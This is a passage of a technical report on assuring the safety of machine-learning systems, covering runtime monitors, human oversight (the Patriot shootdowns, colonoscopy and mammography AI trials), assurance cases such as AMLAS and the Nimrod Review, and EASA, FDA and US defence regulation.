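The weakest premise in many of these systems is that perception is accurate. The theorem assumes that the monitor has the true state, but the monitor only has sensor readings. If an altimeter is accurate to within 10 metres, engineers can add 10 metres to the safety margin. But if a camera system misses an obstacle, it gives no reading for that obstacle, and no fixed margin can correct the error.

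Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of failures. If the backup always works, the rate of uncaught failures is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per hour

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses half of them. The rate becomes

(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1,000 ≈ 1/17,000 per hour

This is about six times higher, and 85% of the uncaught failures happen in fog. Even a monitor that never missed a failure in clear weather would reduce the rate only to one in 20,000 hours. Adding a radar monitor, which fog affects less, or keeping the vehicle parked in fog would help more.

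Testing the monitor raises the same difficulty as testing the whole system. By the 3/p rule, the monitor must catch about 300 independent failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. If the system fails once per 1,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours. For a target of one uncaught failure in a billion hours, the monitor could miss only one failure in a million. Showing this would take three million failures, or three billion hours, as long as testing the complete system directly. Engineers can save time by causing failures deliberately, as Cofer's team did, but these must resemble the failures that happen in service, including how often they happen in fog.

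Some monitors check for inconsistencies within an image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates features in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. A check adapted from GPS receivers then tests whether the locations are consistent with a single aircraft position. One misplaced feature would be inconsistent with the rest. But if the network mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway, all the features could be consistent with the same wrong position.

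### Out-of-distribution detectors and false alarms

Another type of monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ markedly from the training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that this term covers novel objects, corrupted inputs, drifting data and deliberate attacks. It also notes that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so monitors use changes in the data as a proxy for errors.

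This proxy can be wrong in both directions, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. The distribution-shift tests on pandemic-era business records had this problem. Cofer's team gave its confidence monitor the modest role of helping the aircraft resume after an intervention, while other monitors tracked the aircraft's position.

Even a good detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and its scores for failures and for ordinary images follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 99% of failures then also flags about 28% of ordinary images.

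The number of images makes this worse. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of them raises 36 false alarms an hour. For a component that fails once in 1,000 hours, that is 36,000 false alarms for every real failure. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but this delays the switch, and successive images are often so similar that they trigger the same false alarm.

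Unnecessary interventions can also create hazards. An aircraft that stops on a runway may block another that is landing, just as the Navy's idle drone boats endangered other vessels. The backup is then unsafe in some states where the monitor may activate it, so false alarms can undermine the theorem's guarantee as well as reduce performance.

### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary braking in autonomous cars. They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a separate program checks a neural network's obstacle detection. The program uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, it would detect any obstacle at least half a metre tall within 30 metres. The car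 would then have to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

This gives the monitor's perception a definite, testable limit. But Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for an obstacle that the car would safely pass. In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor can use the network's lane detection. The monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores those further away. It can also report an obstacle to the car's planner, which then has a chance to find a safe route before the monitor intervenes.

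Bansal and colleagues proved that this keeps the original guarantee against missed obstacles as long as lane detection works. The proof also assumes that the sensors work, that obstacles are stationary and that a safe action is always available. The guarantee still applies if obstacles move away from the car, but not if they cross its path.

Safety standards normally keep unverified information out of the monitor, so the argument depends on lane detection being independent of obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues define independence as neither function depending on the other's output. In their test system, however, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar, so fog could corrupt both even though neither depends on the other.

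The Synergistic Simplex paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover the case where both functions fail. If each fault then has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection, the paper's formulas give a 62.5% chance of a faulty driving decision with Synergistic Simplex, compared with 50% with Perception Simplex and 75% with no monitor.

The researchers tested the system only in simulation, in clear daylight and without traffic. They simulated missed obstacles by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in all ten runs, while neither monitored version crashed. When the obstacle was near the lane but not in it, Perception Simplex completed one of ten runs and Synergistic Simplex completed seven. In a separate simulator, giving the planner information about the obstacle let the car complete 29 of 39 runs.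 The researchers assumed throughout that lane detection was correct, so these results do not show how the system behaves when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail.

### Certifying safety margins during operation

A safety filter needs an extra margin because its model of the vehicle is never exact. A large margin slows the vehicle down, while a small one may not cover the model's errors. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) presents a method that starts with a large margin and tests smaller ones while the vehicle is moving.

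Suppose a margin is acceptable if the model's error exceeds it less than 10% of the time. The system starts with an evidence score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the margin, and by 0.55 after each step in which it does not. The system certifies the margin when the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin. If the chance of exceeding the margin were 10% or more at every step, the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%, however often the system checked the score.

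Unlike conformal prediction, this test does not need exchangeable data. But the certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point in the past. To use it for the next step, the system needs a known limit on how much the risk could have risen since then, and a fallback margin known to be always safe. An engineer has to justify both, and Trakas and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer applies if the assumed limit is too low.

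They tested the method only in simulation, on a robot in a maze, with 200 runs for each setting. In one setting, certified margins cut the average journey from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. No run used a margin whose estimated risk exceeded the chosen limit. A method that controls errors only on average over time was about as fast, but it exceeded the limit at least once in 65.5% of runs.

That limit was a 30% risk at each step of breaking the rule on how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, not of a collision. Within five steps of the earliest possible certificate, the method's upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region reaches 100%, which makes the guarantee uninformative. A limit of one in 100,000 per step would give a much more useful guarantee. But by the same 3/p rule, certifying a margin to that level with 95% confidence takes at least 300,000 steps without an excessive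 error.

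## Human operators as a safeguard

When a proof does not cover a case and no automatic monitor can check it, developers often rely on a person to catch the model's errors. For example, a doctor looks at the scan as well as the software's answer, or an officer can stop a missile launch. The person acts as both the monitor and the backup controller. No theorem describes how well people do this, so the evidence has to come from accidents, experiments and clinical trials.

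### When a person can correct a model

The argument has four premises:

1. The person has independent information, so that something other than the model's own output can reveal an error.
2. The person has enough time to examine that information and act on it.
3. The person has the skill to judge the case without the model.
4. The person has the authority to overrule the model, in practice as well as on paper.

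The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, had an operator but did not satisfy the first premise. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, recounts the case in an opinion article for Military Times. The machine often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Its software had serious flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. Dickerson concludes that having a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is worse than having no oversight, because it creates false confidence. One case cannot establish that in general, but it does show that a confirmation step gives little protection if the operator cannot tell a harmless stop from a dangerous one.

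Even a well-informed person can make the results worse by overruling correct answers. Suppose the model is wrong in a share e of cases. The person corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share w of the correct answers. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If e is 5%, c is 50% and w is 3%, this comes to about 5.4%, worse than the model alone. The person helps only if w is below about 2.6%. For a model that is wrong in 1% of cases, w would have to be below about 0.5%, so a more accurate model is harder to improve by supervision. The formula counts all errors equally. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up, a hospital might accept a higher w.

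The value of c is hard to predict from how well the person works alone. Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the person, and seeing the model's answer may change the person's judgement.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe it as an immediate failure of judgement at the bedside. Deskilling is a decline over time in what people can do without the tool. Automation bias makes people less likely to catch an error while the model is running, whereas deskilling also matters when the model is switched off or breaks down.

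The letter instead uses the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds growths in the bowel, doctors may spend less effort searching each frame and more on exposing the whole surface and deciding what to do about each growth. In this view, the change is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. This is reasonable, but the safeguard depends on those same skills.

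People also find it difficult to watch for rare events. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, a US Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. Reliable automation makes the problem worse, because long periods without a failure encourage operators to stop checking.

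### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew and the computer had more opportunities to misclassify what it detected.

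In the first accident, the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and it did. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. This second source of information could have shown the crew that the computer was wrong, but it failed.

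Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that people could check again before the system fired. This precaution contributed to the second accident. As Hawley describes it, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a possible launch, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, detected no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18. The director either did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

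The crews had been trained to trust the system. The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, described the operating procedure as largely automatic and poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking.

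The inquiries assigned responsibility differently. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The Defense Science Board often lacked the data to determine exact causes, but it identified three general shortfalls: the identification system performed very poorly, air-defence units shared too little information, and operators had too little control over the battery.

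The board's figures also show why trusting the computer was risky. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, but two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. An operator who saw the system preparing to fire therefore had good reason to doubt it, even though coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down only about one in 20,000.

There was also a strong case for automation. Patriot intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or casualties. After the second accident, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without specific approval. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for this to be practical. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the extra human control would have weakened the defence. Human judgement was not reliable either.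 In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not neutral. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that crews needed more control and different training. The Army has since added checks on launch decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the test script.

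### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

Medicine provides a more direct measurement of unaided skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which prompted the letter on skill reallocation, examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

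The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period and method | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

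The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during AI-assisted colonoscopy, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support.

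However, the number of examinations rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have been more tired or had less time. The study did not record how long they spent inspecting the bowel, so it could not test this explanation. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

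The rate for assisted examinations was also lower than the rate before AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors' attention may have declined by more than the software could make up for, or heavier workloads may have reduced detection with and without AI. The largest falls occurred at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed per examination. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues said that it generated a hypothesis but did not prove it.

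A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI use differed significantly from its rate before.

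This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of attention may have worn off. The inexperienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk that hospitals should measure, but its size and duration are uncertain.

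### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

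Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They focused on interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. A high number suggests that screening is missing cancers, though some interval cancers grow quickly after a scan that was truly clear.

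| Measure | AI-supported screening compared with standard screening |
|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 29% more |
| Interval cancers | 12% fewer |
| Interval cancers of subtypes other than luminal A | 27% fewer |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% in both groups |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower |

The detection and workload figures come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the specificity figure comes from the medical reference service epocrates. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 73.8% in the standard group. It was significantly higher with AI, and the other figures imply a value of about 80%.

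The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether AI-supported screening is worse than standard screening by more than a set margin. This takes less evidence than showing that it is better, but news reports presented the 12% lower rate of interval cancers as a reduction caused by AI. Interval cancers are rare. If they affected two in every 1,000 women in the standard group, that group would have about 106 cases, and a 12% reduction would mean 13 fewer. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 28 in either direction. The evidence that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is not much worse than standard screening.

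The higher sensitivity does not resolve this, because detecting more cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 29% more cancers detected and no change in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Even so, matching standard screening with 44% less reading is a substantial benefit where radiologists are scarce.

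### What a trial of the whole arrangement tests

MASAI tested the radiologists and the software together, so its results reflect any automation bias among the radiologists, rounding errors in the installed program, differences between the women in the trial and the training data, or poor choice of threshold for the second reading. A proof about the model cannot cover most of these problems. If one of them had caused enough missed cancers, the trial could have detected the harm without identifying the cause. Nobody had to define a tumour in terms of pixels either, because later diagnoses supplied the correct answers.

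The trial also tested a reduction in human checking. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, which implies that only about 12% of women in that group had two readers, if extra discussions between radiologists are left out. For the rest, the AI's score replaced the second radiologist. If the software wrongly gives a mammogram a low score, only one person can catch the mistake, and that person may know the score was low.

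This matters when another hospital copies the arrangement. Different scanners or patients could shift the scores so that more cancers get only one reading. Radiologists elsewhere might have less experience or trust the software more. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the comparison with double reading would not show how much AI improves on existing practice. The 12% is also an average over all the women in the trial, so it could hide worse results in a small group.

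A software update raises a similar problem. Radiologists may have learned where the old version tends to fail, and the new one may fail elsewhere. Repeating the trial would require tens of thousands of women and at least two years of follow-up, by which time the developer might have released another version. A hospital could compare the two versions' scores on stored mammograms much sooner, but the comparison would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

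Trials of this size also provide little evidence about very rare failures. If a particular failure never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, the 3/p rule would give 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about one woman in 18,000. That limit may be low enough for a screening programme, but not for a system such as Patriot, where one mistaken launch can kill a crew.

A comparison of screening with and without AI may also fail to reveal a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors become less attentive after using AI, their results in a trial's unassisted group will also suffer, and the AI will appear more useful than it is. This could also happen in mammography if the same radiologists read for both groups. To detect it, a hospital needs a record of their performance before it introduced the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend in their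 letter that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off.

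## Assurance cases and regulatory approval

Before a system enters service, someone has to combine the proofs, test results, monitor designs and trials into one argument and decide whether it is good enough. An assurance case puts this argument in writing. British industry adopted such cases more widely after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some regulators now require them, while others, including civil aviation regulators, mostly give developers a list of objectives to meet. Either way, developers need evidence that the assumptions behind a formal guarantee hold, and that evidence can go out of date while the system is in use.

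### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has five kinds of element:

- A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the vehicle stops at every junction".
- Evidence is a proof, test result, inspection or service record.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- An assumption is a condition that the argument takes as true.
- A counter-argument, which engineers often call a defeater, is a reason why the claim might be false despite the evidence.

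Suppose an airport wants to use a driverless baggage tractor. A neural network detects stop signs in camera images, and a separate laser scanner triggers the brakes when it detects an obstacle. The main claim of the assurance case is that the tractor is acceptably safe on the airport's service roads in daylight, at up to 15 kilometres per hour. The table sets out a short version of the case with invented figures.

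| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than one stop sign in 2,000 | No misses in 6,000 independent approaches | Future approaches will resemble the tested ones | All the tests took place in summer |
| Slight changes to an image do not hide a sign | A robustness proof for changes of up to two grey levels per pixel, around 500 test images | Real disturbances are that small | Dirt on the lens changes pixels by much more |
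| The installed program gives the same answers as the verified network | The two agreed on 100,000 recorded images | The recordings include cases where rounding matters | A software update could change the arithmetic |
| The tractor stops for an aircraft even if it misses a sign | No failures in 300 braking tests | The scanner and the camera fail independently | Heavy rain affects both |

The argument is that the tractor can hit a crossing aircraft only if it misses the sign and the scanner then fails to stop it. By the 3/p rule, the braking tests show with 95% confidence that the scanner fails less than once in 100 cases. If the two failures are independent, both should happen on fewer than one approach in 200,000.

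The robustness proof supports only the second sub-claim. 95% confidence in each sub-claim supports 80% confidence in all four, as with the four premises behind a guarantee. Certainty about the second would raise this only to 85%. More work on the proof would therefore strengthen the case less than testing in winter would.

Engineers can answer a counter-argument with new evidence, a change of design or a narrower claim. They could photograph signs through dirty lenses, fit a lens cleaner, or keep the tractor parked when it rains. Parking it answers the objection about heavy rain, but the airport then needs drivers on wet days.

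### AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building the part of a case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published the guidance in 2021. It has six stages, illustrated here with the tractor:

1. Scoping. The developer takes the safety requirements that the wider hazard analysis has given to the component and describes where it will work. Here, the network must find stop signs on the service roads.
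2. Requirements. The developer turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, such as a maximum miss rate at 20 metres in all expected light.
3. Data. The developer collects images and argues that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A set with no winter images would fail on completeness.
4. Learning. The developer trains a model, tests it internally and records the reasons for the main design choices.
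5. Verification. Testers check the model on data that played no part in its development. A formal proof can supply some of the evidence at this stage.
6. Deployment. The developer integrates the model, tests it in the complete system and plans how to detect broken assumptions and wrong outputs.

Each stage includes a template for the argument, which the developer fills in with specific claims and evidence. The developer may have to return to an earlier stage if a problem arises at a later one. For example, if verification shows that the network misses signs at dusk, the developer may need more images or a different requirement.

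*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists AMLAS among the sources that informed the aviation industry's planned standard for machine learning. The main benefit of AMLAS is that its templates make missing evidence easy to notice. But it leaves the developer and the assessor to decide how much evidence is enough, so a developer could fill in every template with weak evidence.

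### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. Many hazards were still open or unclassified when the work supposedly ended.

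Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. She argued that safety engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm.

In machine learning, this bias can take a statistical form. A network that misses exactly one sign in 2,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 approaches without a miss. If a developer trains ten such networks and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An assurance case that reports only the successful test would look the same as one for a network that passed at the first attempt.

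Defenders of assurance cases can point out that Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and more focused on the main risks. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed that developers search for counter-arguments and record how they resolved each one. Defenders can also reply that a developer may treat a regulator's checklist as paperwork too.

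Confirmation bias is not unique to assurance cases. Recording counter-arguments helps against it only if someone has a reason to find the serious ones. A developer who chooses them without outside review can pick those that are easy to answer, so an independent reviewer with access to the failed tests would provide better protection. It is hard to measure how much assurance cases reduce accidents, because industries often introduce them alongside other reforms.

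### What regulators accept as evidence

EASA, the European aviation regulator, uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements and perform well enough on new and disturbed inputs. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, set out its expectations in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The main policy for US weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023.

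The table compares the evidence that each asks for. The aviation column draws mainly on the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues.

| Assumption | EASA guidance | FDA draft guidance | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement captures the harm | A link to the safety assessment and a declared operating domain | Performance targets set before the study and a clinical reference standard | Evidence that the weapon functions as intended |
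| The running program matches the tested one | Evidence that the move from training computers to flight hardware does not degrade the model | Instructions for checking that a hospital's data suit the device | Verification of hardware and software |
| Attackers and data stay within the assumptions | Representative data, robustness tests and a measurable limit on error with new data | Independent test data, with results by patient group, site and equipment | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt |
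| The component's guarantee carries to the whole system | Verification after integration | A risk assessment that includes users' mistakes | Operational tests of the complete weapon |

A robustness proof could help support the third assumption in the first two columns, but none of the three documents treats such a proof as sufficient for approval. Approval in aviation depends most on how developers built and converted the model, while medicine relies on performance in a sample of patients and defence relies on realistic trials.

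### Aviation

Makers of ordinary avionics software trace each requirement to lines of code and show that their tests exercise every part of the program. Neither method works well for a neural network. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, and a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Learning assurance is EASA's attempt to replace these checks with evidence about the data and the training. One of its objectives is a quantified limit on generalisation error, which Clavière's partition method might provide for a network with a few inputs.

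EASA is turning this guidance into rules. EASA (2026) describes two recent documents:

- NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.
- Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, develops the agency's guidance further and supports future rules. It follows an issue of March 2024 that covered AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them.

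Unmanned Airspace reports that NPA 2025-07 also covers these two levels of AI and EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Both documents are proposals. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it expects applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

The joint industry standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the US-based SAE International calls ARP6983, is also unfinished. A first vote produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.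 It leaves out information security and human factors, which separate reports cover.

The standard also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades functions from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue covers C and below, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. For airliners, regulators generally expect failures in category C to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for category A. By the 3/p rule, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could support the category C figure after one year without a failure, but would need 10,000 years for category A. The standard therefore covers functions whose reliability operators could eventually check in service.

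The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has concentrated on individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its main concern about ED-324 is that the standard emphasises the development process over the finished model. The FAA would rather see evidence about the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to input changes. The concern is reasonable after Nimrod, because people can follow a process and still miss the hazard. But tests of the finished model cover only a sample of cases, so evidence about the data and the training is still useful.

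Collins Aerospace tried the FAA's approach on a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is in category D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved document. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. Cofer, one of the three authors, works for Collins. Approval of a low-risk advisory tool is also weak evidence that these processes would work for networks that control an aircraft.

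### Medicine

The FDA's draft guidance covers several ways a test can mislead. A model could learn to recognise a scanner instead of the disease if all the diseased patients in a dataset were scanned on the same machine, or a ruler if photographs of skin cancer often include one. A test set with the same flaw would not reveal this. The FDA therefore wants to know whether the test data are independent, for example because they come from different clinical sites, and whether the developers had no access to them. Keeping the data from developers also makes it harder for them to run many tests and choose the best result.

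This document dates from January 2025 and is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources permit.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get such changes approved in advance by submitting a plan. The plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, even if software updates the model automatically.

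Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version from before those changes. This keeps a series of small updates from lowering the standard for later devices without a direct review.

Evidence about what happens after approval is sparse. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (npj Digital Medicine, 2024) covered 692 public summaries of devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. It found that 62 of them (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study planned in advance to follow the device in use. This figure is widely quoted, including by Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) in *The Open-Box Fallacy*.

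The figure describes only what the summaries contain. A manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it there, and a planned study may never take place. Konrad and colleagues later blur the distinction between what summaries report and what manufacturers do by writing that 9% of devices include a prospective surveillance plan. The figure is good evidence that the public usually cannot see how a device will be followed up, but weaker evidence of how many manufacturers follow up their devices.

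*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices' effects on patients remain largely unmeasured, though this doesn't show that those devices are harmful.

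*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that, of the AI devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, 5.2% had reports of adverse events after reaching the market and 5.8% had recalls, both lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. These rates are somewhat reassuring, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of adverse events has much missing or misleading information and omits risks from unrepresentative training data. Hospitals may also record a tumour missed by a model as an ordinary missed diagnosis and never report the software.

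The FDA may soon rely more heavily on this kind of monitoring. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Accepting more uncertainty would be hard to justify unless manufacturers had to monitor their devices and publish the results.

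### Defence

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so the strength of the evidence depends on how demanding the tests are and who judges the results.

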